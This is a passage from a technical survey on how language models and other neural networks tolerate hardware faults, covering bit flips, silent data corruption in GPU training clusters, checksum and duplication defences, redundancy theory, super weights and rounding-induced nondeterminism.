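Unlike Huang and colleagues, Xie and colleagues found earlier layers somewhat more vulnerable. This may be because Huang and colleagues tested depth with one flip at the first token, while Xie and colleagues injected errors into all components of a block at a set rate. While the model processes the prompt, an error in an early block also corrupts more of the key-value cache than an error in a late one.

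### What the averages hide

Huang and colleagues' results for separate bit positions suggest that an average loss of one or two points comes from a few flips that ruin the output while most do nothing, rather than from every flip making the model slightly worse. On BoolQ, flips in the top exponent bit of Phi's activations lowered accuracy from 84.0% to 62.8%. With flips in other positions, accuracy ranged from 80.5% to 92.9%. The top of that range is well above the fault-free score, so these measurements are quite noisy. But if flips in one of sixteen positions lower accuracy by 21.2 points and flips in the others have no effect, the average loss is 1.3 points, the same loss Huang and colleagues measured for flips at random positions.

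The distinction matters most for flipped weights, which persist from one question to the next. Suppose a model answers 84% of questions correctly, and that 1.5% of weight flips reduce this to zero while the rest have no effect. Average accuracy after a flip is 82.7%, but out of a thousand servers with one flip each, 985 still answer 84% of questions correctly and 15 give useless answers to everybody until someone notices.

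*Rotated Robustness* (2026) flipped random bits in the 8-bit weights of OPT-125M, a small language model, and occasionally the model's output broke down. Replaying the faults from those trials one at a time revealed single bits that could cause the breakdown on their own. An attacker who can choose which bits to flip could therefore disable a model with far fewer flips than random faults would require.

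In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) flipped many bits at once in the weights of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, at error rates from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁴ per bit. They tested the models on competition mathematics and programming, and sorted the corrupted answers into faulty reasoning, drift between languages, premature endings and meaningless tokens. In mathematics, the corrupted answers shifted gradually from faulty reasoning towards meaningless tokens as the error rate increased. In programming, faulty reasoning dominated up to a rate of 10⁻⁹, and above that rate all corrupted answers consisted of meaningless tokens.

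The bit arithmetic predicts a sudden change at about that rate. Each 16-bit floating-point weight has one top exponent bit, so a model with 7 billion weights has an average of 0.7 flips in those bits at a rate of 10⁻¹⁰, and seven at 10⁻⁹. Half of the trials have no such flip at the lower rate, and almost none avoid one at the higher. The larger number of weights would also explain why some larger models in the study began to fail at lower rates than smaller ones. At 10⁻¹², a 7-billion-weight model would have a flip in any bit in only about one trial in nine. Most wrong answers at that rate must therefore be ordinary mistakes, so they are little evidence of what mild hardware faults do.

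Attention and the MLPs were the most sensitive components. The table of input embeddings, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, was the most robust, probably because a flipped bit in a token's vector has no effect unless the token occurs in the text. Wen and colleagues list typical error rates of 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹ for data-centre memory with error correction and 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁸ for on-chip memory at normal voltage. The error rate at which performance on programming tasks collapsed is well above the range for data-centre memory but within the range for on-chip memory.

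### Silent data corruption in data centres

*Silent data corruption* occurs when a hardware fault changes a result without triggering an error. It happens regularly in large training runs, because thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic, work on one model for weeks or months. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites figures from Meta and Google. During 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs, Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to silent corruption, or one per 3.5 million GPU-hours. Google estimated one event every week or two while training its Gemini models.

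For *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran a detector called AEGIS at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, for 35 million GPU-hours and confirmed 18 incidents on 13 GPUs. That is one per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days on 10,000 GPUs. The rate may exceed Meta's because the detector also finds corruption that does not interrupt the run.

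Every incident Lei and colleagues found came from a defective GPU that could fail again, rather than from a passing particle. Second-hand evidence supports this. According to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, a software vendor's collection of case reports, Meta now sees about one silent fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million from cosmic rays. Unlike the random one-off bit flips in most injection experiments, real faults recur on the same chip and often depend on the data. Lei and colleagues traced one defect to a matrix multiplication whose correct result was −8.58 × 10²⁰. The GPU usually computed it correctly, but sometimes returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. When they ran the same small training job 50 times on this GPU, only one run went wrong.

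Defects of this kind are hard to find with general tests. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters and report that standard stress tests miss more than 60% of such devices. Lei and colleagues, also at ByteDance, report that a standard diagnostic suite detects about 70%, a much higher rate, perhaps because the two teams refer to different tests. Testing only new chips is also not enough, because only a quarter of the faults in Zheng and colleagues' sample appeared before deployment. Another quarter appeared in the first two months of use, a tenth within six months, and 40% after about a year.

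In one case Zheng and colleagues describe, engineers started ten training runs from the same saved state. The first two runs showed sudden spikes in the *loss*, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The next two ran normally, and later ones spiked again at different steps. A software bug would normally recur at the same step, so the engineers suspected the hardware and eventually found a defective GPU. ByteDance now makes training fully deterministic, so that two groups of healthy GPUs given the same input must produce identical bits. After an anomaly, the system runs the same data on both groups, looks for the first difference, and removes the suspect machines. Zheng and colleagues say that training resumes within an hour of isolating the fault, and that the method has resolved 40 incidents.

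### What corrupted arithmetic does to training

Ma and colleagues had access to 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They trained identical models side by side on a faulty server and a healthy one, which let them measure the corruption at three levels.

To test components individually, the researchers replaced each wrong result with the correct one before the next component ran. On the worst server, an average of 2.9% of the numbers attention produced were wrong, while several servers made no errors in this test. Some of the wrong numbers differed from the correct ones by a factor of more than 100.

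In tests of single training steps, errors spread through the whole step before the correct weights were restored. The resulting error in the gradients never exceeded 5.1% of the gradients' norm.

Ma and colleagues left the errors uncorrected throughout whole training runs. When they trained a model from scratch, the loss stayed almost identical to that on the healthy server, but the weights drifted steadily away. The weights drifted at similar speeds on most servers, even though the error rates differed widely. Ma and colleagues infer that the corruption only starts the divergence, which then grows by itself. This divergence need not make the model worse. When they fine-tuned Mistral-7B on question-answering tasks, the results on most faulty servers differed from the healthy results no more than they would have if the training data had been shuffled differently.

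One server was a severe exception. The loss spiked near the end of training on a reading-comprehension task, and the finished model scored zero, compared with 90.8% accuracy on the healthy server. Other runs had similar spikes earlier and recovered, so the damage from a fault depended partly on how much training remained to repair it. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics* describes related experiments on faulty hardware, in which the impact of faults correlated strongly with how stable the training was.

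Each model in these experiments ran entirely on one faulty server. In a large cluster, a single server contributes a small share of each update, which dilutes moderate errors, but an infinite value can still spread to every machine. Ma and colleagues also noticed that their measurements slowed the chips and made faults rarer, so they may have underestimated the corruption inside individual components.

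Injection experiments help explain why some faults last. Xia and colleagues corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time, in 1% of the training steps of two small models. Errors in values and in the MLP raised the loss sharply, but the effect faded as training continued. Errors in queries and keys hardly changed the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end. As described above, attention limits the size of these errors, so they look harmless, but the misdirected attention still affects the weight updates. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) likewise reports both short spikes and lasting changes to the weights in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. Its remedy is to watch for abnormal updates and recompute the latest training step when one appears.

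### Checksums, range limits and duplication

A *checksum* can verify a matrix multiplication without repeating it. Suppose a chip multiplies

A = [1 2; 3 4] and W = [5 6; 7 8], with the correct result Y = [19 22; 43 50]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The columns of A add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying this short row by W gives 62 and 72, which must equal the column sums of Y. If a flip turns the 43 into 107, the first column of Y adds up to 126 instead of 62, which reveals the error. The check needs one extra row, however many rows A has.

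Floating-point rounding makes the two sums differ slightly even without a fault, so the check needs a tolerance. Ma and colleagues found that checksums did not reliably detect the corruption on their faulty servers. Lei and colleagues explain that detection is difficult because ordinary rounding errors in bfloat16 can exceed the tolerance and set off many false alarms. AEGIS therefore computes its checksums with the higher precision that GPUs use internally, and recomputes suspicious results while the GPU would otherwise be idle. AEGIS slowed training by 0.86%.

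Xie and colleagues avoid the rounding problem because their models multiply integers, for which the sums match exactly. Their system, ReaLM, ignores errors too small or too few to matter and recomputes only when the number of large errors passes a threshold. In a simulated chip, it added 1.42% to the area and 1.79% to the power. At 0.72 volts instead of the normal 0.9, errors in calculating keys raised the perplexity of OPT-1.3B by 18.54 without protection and by 0.29 with it. For this calculation, ReaLM used 23% less energy than earlier protection methods. For the down-projection and the last attention matrix, it saved only about 3%, because errors in these components can rarely be ignored.

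Huang and colleagues check only the components they consider fragile, which include these same two. This recovered 80 to 90% of the lost accuracy with about 31% of the work of checking every multiplication. They estimated the work from the number of operations rather than measuring running time. Their explanation about dimensions is doubtful, but this makes little practical difference because Xie and colleagues' account leads to the same choice of components.

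A *range limit* treats unusually large values as errors. It would catch a 32,768 among activations near 1, but not a wrong value of ordinary size. The limit must also be high enough to allow the few very large activations that language models produce in normal operation. Huang and colleagues tried something similar by running Phi's down-projections in 8-bit integers, which cannot represent extreme values. On ARC, this raised accuracy with a fault from 81.8% to 83.0% but lowered accuracy without one from 85.2% to 84.4%. On these figures, the change improves average accuracy only if faults affect more than about 40% of questions, far more often than any operator reports.

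Xia and colleagues combine several protections for training. They compute queries and keys twice and compare the results, and for the rest of the forward pass they monitor how much the residual stream grows in selected blocks. If either check fails, the system repeats the step. They protect gradients by multiplying the loss by 2¹⁵ and dividing the gradients by the same factor before the update. A gradient of 2⁻²⁰ in bfloat16 has a 0 in the exponent bit with place value 16, so flipping that bit makes the gradient 65,536 times larger. After scaling, the bit is 1, and the same flip makes the gradient 65,536 times smaller, which does little harm. A flip in the top exponent bit remains dangerous because the scaled gradient is still below 2, so that bit is still 0.

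They tested the combination on two models with 1 billion and 0.6 billion weights. When each fault corrupted 100,000 numbers, unprotected training broke down, while protected training ended with a perplexity about 0.17 above normal. The protection slowed training by 1.65% for the larger model and 6.76% for the smaller.

During ordinary use, operators can duplicate only the step where errors do the most harm. Huang and colleagues compute the first token of an answer twice and start again if the two results differ. This detected 82% of the faults that lowered accuracy and lengthened the wait for the first token by 3.4%. Most of the missed faults had corrupted the key-value cache while the model read the prompt, so both computations used the same wrong cache and produced the same wrong token.

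## Redundancy, and what networks lose when parts are removed

Computing a result twice can reveal an error, but not which of the two results is right. A third computation can settle this by majority vote, as long as the part that counts the votes works. In *Probabilistic Logics* (1956), the mathematician John von Neumann tried to design reliable computers in which every component, including the vote counter, sometimes fails. According to *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025), he expected this to be possible because brains carry out long chains of computation with unreliable cells.

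### A majority of three

Suppose three copies of a circuit each give a wrong yes-or-no answer with probability p, independently of one another. The majority is wrong if at least two copies are wrong, which has probability 3p² − 2p³. The voter reverses its output with probability e. The final answer is wrong if the majority is wrong and the voter works, or if the majority is right and the voter fails:

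p′ = e + (1 − 2e)(3p² − 2p³)

An engineer can then triplicate the whole arrangement and vote again.

| Voter's error rate e | Before voting | After 1 vote | After 2 | After 3 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.037 | 0.014 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.104 | 0.105 | 0.106 | 0.107 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.217 | 0.272 | 0.309 | 0.5 |

*Error rate after repeated majority votes among three copies.*

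The error rate can't settle below e, the voter's own error rate, because nothing corrects the last voter's errors. With e = 0.08, voting makes a circuit with a 10% error rate slightly worse but improves one with a 30% error rate. With e = 0.20, every round adds more errors than it removes, and the output eventually becomes no better than random.

The threshold between these outcomes is e = 1/6. If p is slightly below one half, a perfect vote multiplies its distance from one half by 1.5, and the voter's own errors multiply that distance by 1 − 2e. The product 1.5(1 − 2e) exceeds 1 only if e is below 1/6. A perfect vote multiplies the distance by less than 1.5 when p is further from one half, so a voter with e of 1/6 or more can't help at any p below one half. If p is above one half, most copies are usually wrong, and a good voter makes the result worse.

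Sun extended the calculation to votes among more copies. The threshold rises to 23% for five copies and 27% for seven, and approaches 50% as the number of copies grows. But adding copies can't bring the final error rate below the voter's own.

### The cost of a complete computer

A computer also has to combine different signals, and their errors add up. If a gate fails with probability e and each of its three inputs is wrong with probability p, its output can be wrong with probability up to e + 3p. Von Neumann therefore alternated ordinary gates with votes. This design keeps errors under control only if each component fails less than 0.73% of the time, although he noted that more voting at each step could raise that limit. When components fail 0.41% of the time, 2% of the outputs are still wrong.

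The design also needs about three times as many components for each step added to the longest chain of gates, so a chain of 20 steps would need about 3.5 billion. Von Neumann called the procedure impractical and instead proposed *multiplexing*, which carries each signal on a large bundle of wires. The bundle means "yes" if nearly all its wires are on and "no" if nearly all are off.

A computing step can double the share of wrong wires in a bundle, so it is followed by a restoring step that sends the wires through majority gates in random groups of three. If 10% of the wires are wrong and the gates work, 2.8% are wrong afterwards. The groups must be random because wires that come from the same gate are wrong together. If the components are reliable enough, the designer can make the chance that a whole bundle gives the wrong signal as small as they want by adding wires.

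Evans and Schulman, whose proof Sun reworks, found a limit that applies to every circuit design. A gate that flips its output with probability e passes on at most (1 − 2e)² of the information it receives about any one input. Information is therefore lost along each path through the circuit, but if every gate has k inputs, the number of paths can multiply by k at each level. For functions of many inputs, reliable computation requires k(1 − 2e)² to be greater than 1. With three-input gates, e must be below 21%.

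Even below this limit, a reliable circuit must be deeper than one made of perfect gates. For functions of many inputs computed with three-input gates, the formula gives a minimum depth about 4% greater at e = 1% and 68% greater at e = 10%. The limit and the minimum depth are necessary conditions, so a design that meets both may still fail. An exact noise threshold exists for *formulas*, which are circuits where each gate's output goes to only one place. *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (2007) gives it as (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.9%, for two-input gates.

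### How many neurons a network can lose

Neural networks have long had a reputation for degrading gracefully without being designed to. In *When Neurons Fail*, El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017) worked out when this is guaranteed. They point out that a network with the minimum number of neurons for its task can't lose any and still perform it. Graceful degradation therefore depends on surplus neurons, which most networks have because nobody knows the minimum in advance.

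Suppose a network's output is always within ε′ of the correct value, and its users can accept an error of ε. The network has one layer of neurons with outputs between 0 and 1. A crashed neuron outputs 0, so the result changes by at most that neuron's output weight. If the largest such weight is w, the network can lose any

(ε − ε′)/w

neurons. With ε = 0.05, ε′ = 0.02 and w = 0.01, it can lose three. No larger number is safe in general, because the crashed neurons may be the ones with the largest weights, on an input that fully activates them.

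If an engineer splits each neuron into two identical ones, each with half the output weight, the network can lose six neurons instead of three. But it also has twice as many neurons, so the fraction it can lose in the worst case is unchanged.

In a deep network, the error from one failed neuron spreads to every neuron in the next layer. Let each layer have N neurons and a largest weight w, and let K be the steepest slope of a neuron's response. If a neuron in layer l of L fails, the bound on the output error becomes

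C × w × (KNw)^(L − l)

where C is the largest value a faulty neuron can send. Each later layer multiplies the error by up to KNw, which acts as a worst-case error gain. With K = 0.25, N = 100 and w = 0.08, this gain is 2, and a failure ten layers before the last one counts about a thousand times as much as a failure in the last layer. With w = 0.02, the gain is 0.5, and the early failure counts a thousandth as much.

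Adding spare neurons therefore helps only if the weights become smaller, because otherwise the larger N makes the bound worse. A smaller K also improves the bound, but El Mhamdi and Guerraoui note that it makes each neuron less able to distinguish inputs, so the network may take longer to train and need more neurons.

For crashed neurons, C is 1. If a faulty neuron can send any value, C has no limit, and no network can tolerate even one such neuron. That case is realistic for language models, since one flipped exponent bit can turn 0.5 into 32,768.

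Engineers can compute the bound from the network's structure and weights, whereas testing every set of ten crashed neurons in a network of 1,000 would take about 2.6 × 10²³ trials. But like the product of layer gains, the bound can be far too pessimistic for deep networks. It also covers only plain layered networks, without residual connections or normalization.

### Random failures and narrow layers

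Hardware faults rarely hit the worst possible set of neurons. In *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*, El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019) assume instead that each neuron crashes independently with a small probability p. They compare two extreme networks whose correct output is 1. One averages 1,000 neurons that each output 1, and the other uses a single neuron and ignores the rest. If p is 0.001, both lose 0.1% of their output on average. The averaging network typically loses between 0 and 0.2%, while the single-neuron network usually loses nothing but loses its entire output one time in a thousand.

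In networks that resemble the averaging one, a layer of N neurons contributes variance to the output error in proportion to 1/N. The contributions from different layers add up, so one narrow layer can dominate the total. If all layers are equally important and equally likely to suffer crashes, layers of 1,000, 1,000 and 10 neurons give about 23 times the variance of three layers of 670, although both networks have 2,010 neurons. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call the narrow layer a single point of failure.

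Making a network wider reduces how much the error varies from one set of crashes to another, but not the average error. Training removes part of that average. By the end of training, small changes to the weights raise the loss on some inputs and lower it on others, and to first order these effects of random crashes cancel on average.

The theory requires crash rates of at most about one in a thousand, layers of at least about a hundred neurons, neighbouring neurons that compute similar things, and smooth neuron responses. The common ReLU neuron, which outputs its summed input when that is positive and zero otherwise, has a kink that can invalidate the approximation. In experiments on handwritten digits, the variance did fall as 1/N, although the researchers had trained those networks to be smooth. Among three large image networks, those with wider layers tolerated crashes better, but the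 researchers compared them on only one image.

For stronger guarantees, El-Mhamdi and colleagues run several copies of the network and take the median output, which extends majority voting to continuous values. If three copies output 0.9, 0.9 and 32,768, the mean is almost 11,000 but the median is 0.9. For a digit-recognition task, they wanted crashes to push the error past a set limit in at most one case in 100,000. Their algorithm gave a first layer of 500 neurons and 20 copies of the network. They assume the copies crash independently. The copies all have the same trained weights, so the median can't correct a mistake the network learned in training.

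### The price in extra parameters

Engineers can train a larger network instead of copying one. In *A Study of Deep Learning Robustness Against Computation Failures*, Vialatte and Leduc-Primeau (2017) measured how much larger it must be. They trained many networks on handwritten digits in the ordinary way, with dropout, and injected faults only after training. In one set of tests, a fault replaced a neuron's input sum with a random value from the permitted range. In the other, they assumed the hardware would detect the fault and substitute zero.

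They divided the size of the smallest network that reached a given accuracy without faults by the size of the smallest that reached it with faults. A ratio of 0.5 means that the network needed twice as many parameters to tolerate the faults. At fault rates around one in a thousand, a larger network could often restore the original accuracy. For convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, the ratio stayed close to 1 up to a threshold fault rate and then fell quickly, so tolerating faults beyond that threshold took many more parameters. Stricter accuracy targets lowered the threshold.

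When the hardware detected faulty values and replaced them with zero, the network size needed to tolerate faults grew more slowly, and convolutional networks tolerated fault rates of around one in a hundred. More layers sometimes helped as well. Two-layer networks were the most accurate without faults, but deeper ones were more accurate once at least five in 10,000 values were faulty.

The study used only ten random sets of faults for each measurement, and the hardware limited every neuron's output to between 0 and 1. The study's results don't carry over to language models, whose activations have no such limit.

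### Training networks to tolerate missing parts

Dropout trains a network with randomly chosen neurons removed at each step. Because any neuron may be missing, the others have to produce a usable answer without it, so the network learns to spread information over many neurons.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues trained small networks at ten dropout rates and then crashed 5% of the neurons in the first layer. In about 94% of pairs, the network trained with more dropout had the smaller error under crashes. Their formula for the variance ranked the networks about equally well without any crash tests. Bounds based on the size of the weights did much worse.

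Other kinds of *regularization*, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely, can have a similar effect. Duddu, Rao and Balas (2019), in *Towards Enhancing Fault Tolerance in Neural Networks*, trained two image classifiers with the same architecture, one with a penalty on large weights and one without. The penalty reduced the standard deviation of the weights from 0.45 to 0.05. The researchers then set random parts of each network to zero:

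| Damage | Accuracy with the penalty | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of weights | 84.8% | 54.5% |
| 50% of convolutional filters | 79.9% | 51.4% |
| 60% of neurons | 93.5% | 69.1% |

Their explanation is that without the penalty, a few weights become much more important than the rest, and losing those ruins the result. This fits the bound in *When Neurons Fail*, which depends on the largest weights.

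Duddu and colleagues found that heavily penalized networks became less accurate even without faults, so they proposed training the feature-extracting layers separately from the final classifier. They also suggest using the gap between training and test accuracy to predict fault tolerance, since a large gap indicates overfitting. El-Mhamdi and colleagues are more cautious about this link, citing earlier evidence that some networks do well on new data but tolerate faults badly.

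*Fault-aware training* injects the faults engineers expect, such as noisy or missing weights, into a network as it learns. Duddu and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that many of these methods are equivalent to ordinary weight penalties. Optimizing directly for the worst fault gives stronger guarantees but takes much more computation.

Dropout also prepares a network only for the damage it simulates. It sets neurons to zero, so it does not train the network to handle a neuron that wrongly outputs a large value such as 32,768. It removes neurons independently, whereas neurons that share a hardware circuit can fail together. Duddu and colleagues describe how one broken arithmetic unit can zero out neurons in several layers, because each layer sends part of its work to that unit.

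Senysh and Bychkov (2025), in *Functional Stability of Software-Hardware Neural Network Implementation*, describe a network in which every neuron runs on its own cheap microcontroller, so a neuron can fail as a physical part. They claim that a network trained with dropout keeps its accuracy when up to 15% of its neurons fail. Their example has two hidden layers of ten neurons each, so 15% of the hidden neurons is three. The argument bounds the expected effect of losing a neuron, which doesn't rule out severe damage if three particular neurons fail. In the version with a single output neuron, losing that neuron leaves the network with no answer, however redundant the hidden layers are.

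### Removing whole layers

Large networks can often keep working after losing whole layers, depending on how their layers connect. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) deleted layers from trained image classifiers without retraining them. Removing almost any layer from VGG, a network without residual connections, reduced its accuracy to about the level of guessing. Removing one block from a residual network with 54 blocks hardly changed its accuracy, unless the block was one of the few that change the resolution of the image representation. The residual network's error rose gradually as they deleted more blocks.

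They explain the difference by counting paths. At each residual block, information can pass through the block's computation or around it, so 54 blocks give 2⁵⁴ possible paths. Deleting a block removes half of them. A plain network has only one path through its layers, so deleting any layer breaks it.

The count may exaggerate the redundancy, since all these paths share the same 54 blocks and so don't fail independently. A simpler explanation is that a block outputs x + F(x), so deleting it leaves x. If F(x) is small compared with x, the next block receives an input close to the one it received in training. Deleting a layer from a plain network gives the next layer numbers that represent something different from what it was trained to process.

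Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) ran similar tests on language models in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. They deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones, again without retraining, and the models kept 72 to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. Middle layers were the easiest to remove, and changing the first and last layers did the most damage. The result is remarkable for such a crude change, but a model that has lost 5 to 28% of its accuracy on every token is seriously impaired. By comparison, one random bit flip lowers a model's accuracy by a few percentage points on average.

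This tolerance may also be a sign of waste. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui observe that if a network works equally well without certain neurons, its designers could have left them out. The same applies to layers, and engineers do delete layers to reduce the computation a model needs. A trimmed model has less redundancy to absorb a fault.

### Later layers that compensate

Some of the tolerance comes from the remaining layers, which change their output when another part is missing. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) named this behavior. The researchers removed one attention layer at a time from a language model with 7 billion parameters and measured how much each later layer contributed to the score of the predicted token. After a removal, a later attention layer often contributed more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading token, lowered it less. The model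 was trained without dropout, so training with missing parts can't explain the effect.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. In several families of models, later layers compensated for the loss, but incompletely. The amount of compensation varied greatly from one text to another, and sometimes the later layers overcorrected.

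One cause was the final normalization, which made up for up to 30% of a removed head's direct effect. If removing a head shortens the final vector from 10 to 9, normalization enlarges the remaining parts by 11%. This raises the correct token's score only if those parts, taken together, already add to that score. Rushing and Nanda also found small groups of neurons that normally offset a head's contribution and stop doing so when the head is removed.

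Self-repair is therefore a weak basis for a safety argument. It depends on what the other layers happen to compute, and these experiments tested only how networks respond to missing information, not to large wrong values in the residual stream.

### Removing experts

Mixture-of-experts models seem well suited to losing parts, because each token uses only a few of the experts. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) tested this on large recent models in *REAP the Experts*. They ranked experts by how strongly the router selects them and how large their outputs are, then deleted the lowest-ranked ones. Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi-K2 performed almost as well on code generation and tool use with half their experts removed as they did intact.

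This was a careful selection, so it doesn't show that a model could lose a random half of its experts. The router also chose only among the remaining experts. If a server that holds some experts fails and the router keeps sending tokens to it, those tokens get no expert output or a wrong one. Operators can prevent this by making the router skip the failed experts, as long as they detect the failure.

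A few experts are indispensable. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) removed three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B (128 in each of 48 layers). Removing this 0.05% of the experts caused the model to produce repetitive, uninformative text.

### When one weight is enough

In the most extreme case, a model fails after losing a single weight. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one weight of Llama-7B to zero. The model's average accuracy on standard tests fell from about 70% to 35%, roughly the level of guessing, and its perplexity rose about a thousandfold. When they removed some 7,000 other unusually large weights but kept that one, average accuracy fell by only about one percentage point.

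The critical weight, which Yu and colleagues call a *super weight*, is in the down-projection of an early block. It produces one extremely large activation, which the residual connections carry to all later blocks. When they removed the weight but restored this activation by hand, the model regained only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also have other effects. The super experts have a similar role, since they also produce very large activations through their down-projections.

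Large networks may spread their function evenly across most of their weights and still fail if one of a few critical weights is removed. Random damage seldom hits one of these. If a model has 7 billion weights and only one is a super weight, a fault that zeroes one weight at random has a one in 7 billion chance of hitting it.

Protecting against this fault should take little extra memory or computation, because so few weights are critical. An operator could store three copies of each and compare them before use, taking the majority value as in von Neumann's scheme. This would protect the stored weights, but a fault could still corrupt the large activation after the model has computed it.

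### Which damage each architecture absorbs

The four designs below can overlap. Most mixture-of-experts language models also have residual connections, and an operator can run several copies of any model as an ensemble.

| Architecture | Damage it usually absorbs | Damage it does not absorb |
|---|---|---|
| Plain deep network | Loss of a few neurons in wide layers, especially after training with dropout or weight penalties | Loss of a whole layer; loss of neurons in a narrow layer; very large wrong values |
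| Residual network | Loss of one middle block; part of the effect of a lost attention head | Loss of the first block or of a block that changes resolution; loss of a super weight; large wrong values in the residual stream |
| Mixture of experts | Faults in experts that the current token doesn't use; removal of well-chosen experts | Loss of a super expert; faults in the router or in parts that every token uses |
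| Ensemble with a vote or median | Any fault, however large, that affects only a minority of the copies | A faulty voter; wrong inputs or stored values that all copies share; mistakes that most copies have learned |

The ensemble is the only design here that handles very large wrong values as easily as missing ones, but three copies need about three times the computation. Three identical copies of Llama-7B all depend on the same super weight, but if it fails in one copy, the other two can outvote that copy. Voting can't correct a mistake that all three learned in training. Separately trained models may not all make that mistake, unless their training has given them the same weakness.

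## Models that take their own output as input

Spare neurons and residual connections can absorb an error during one pass through a language model's layers. Any error that remains in the final scores either leaves the chosen token unchanged or changes it, as in the invoice example, where 1.08 became 1.88. Once the token has changed, the size of the original error hardly matters, because the model continues from the new token.

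### How rounding changes a text

Even a rounding error can change the text a model generates if two tokens are almost tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show two runs of a model on the same question that produced the same text up to a certain word. In one run, the next word was "know", with a probability of 49.75% against 43.91% for "have". In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Both runs used *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most probable token, so the choice of token was not random. The model computed in bfloat16, a number format in which neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. The first pair of probabilities corresponds to scores about 0.125 apart, so one rounding step in a score between 16 and 32 would explain the switch.

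The rounding varies because a computer can get slightly different sums when it adds the same numbers in a different order. Just above 1, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. If a chip adds 0.0016 and 0.0027 first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half that distance, so adding 1 rounds up to 1.0078. If it starts with 1 and adds the small numbers one at a time, each addition rounds back to 1. GPUs split long sums into parts, and the split depends on the type of GPU, the number of GPUs, and the *batch size*, which is the number of requests they process together.

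Yuan and colleagues varied all three, running four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in 12 configurations. Two were *reasoning models*, which write out a long *chain of thought* before answering. For one of these, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the configurations produced different texts on over 90% of 500 mathematics problems. With 32-bit arithmetic, the texts differed on only 2.2% of the problems. Long answers are more likely to diverge because they contain more near-ties. If rounding changes the leading token at one position in a thousand, a text of 3,000 tokens has only a 5% chance of containing no such change.

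A different token is usually not a mistake. Nearly all the texts diverged, but the standard deviation of accuracy across the configurations was only about one percentage point. It was 9 points on AIME 2024, a competition test, but that test has only 30 problems. Tossing a coin for each problem would give the same standard deviation, so the greedy runs differed about as much as independent attempts could. If two models are compared on a single greedy run of such a test, the difference in their scores may be due mostly to rounding.

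Users of hosted models can't control the batch size, because it depends on how many other people are sending requests. In 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab identified this as the main reason identical requests get different answers. Willison (2025) notes that the company's report rejects the common explanation that the result depends on which part of the chip finishes first. According to Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab got 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs.

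One remedy is to make the chip add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how engineers built this into SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. Morph, which sells a code-editing model, reports that all outputs matched after the change and that full determinism added about 34% overhead. Yuan and colleagues instead store the weights in 16 bits and calculate in 32. Outputs then diverged on fewer than 3.4% of problems, and the method used 34% less memory than storing everything in 32 bits. Neither method makes a model more accurate.

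### Training on correct histories

A wrong token matters more if it takes the model into a situation that its training did not cover. In the main stage of training, a language model predicts each token of an existing text from the tokens that came before it in that text, even if its earlier predictions were wrong. When the model writes its own text, its mistakes stay in the text, so it may have to continue from a passage unlike anything in its training data. Researchers call this mismatch between training and generation *exposure bias*.

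The same problem arises in *imitation learning*, where a machine learns a task from an expert's demonstrations. Recordings of a good driver show the road mostly from the middle of the lane, so a car trained on them has few examples of how to steer back if it drifts towards the edge. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting total error can grow with the square of the task's length.

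Suppose the task has T steps, and each step costs between 0 (the car is on the road) and 1 (it is off the road). In situations from the expert's own runs, the learner chooses a wrong action with average probability e. Until its first mistake, the learner meets the same situations as the expert. The chance that its first mistake comes at a given step is therefore at most its error rate at that step, and over all T steps these rates add up to Te. After a mistake, the learner may be in unfamiliar situations and pay the full cost at every remaining step, which is at most T. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

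Te × T = T²e

With an error rate e of 0.001 and T = 100 steps, this gives 10. If each mistake affected only its own step, the expected cost would be Te, or 0.1.

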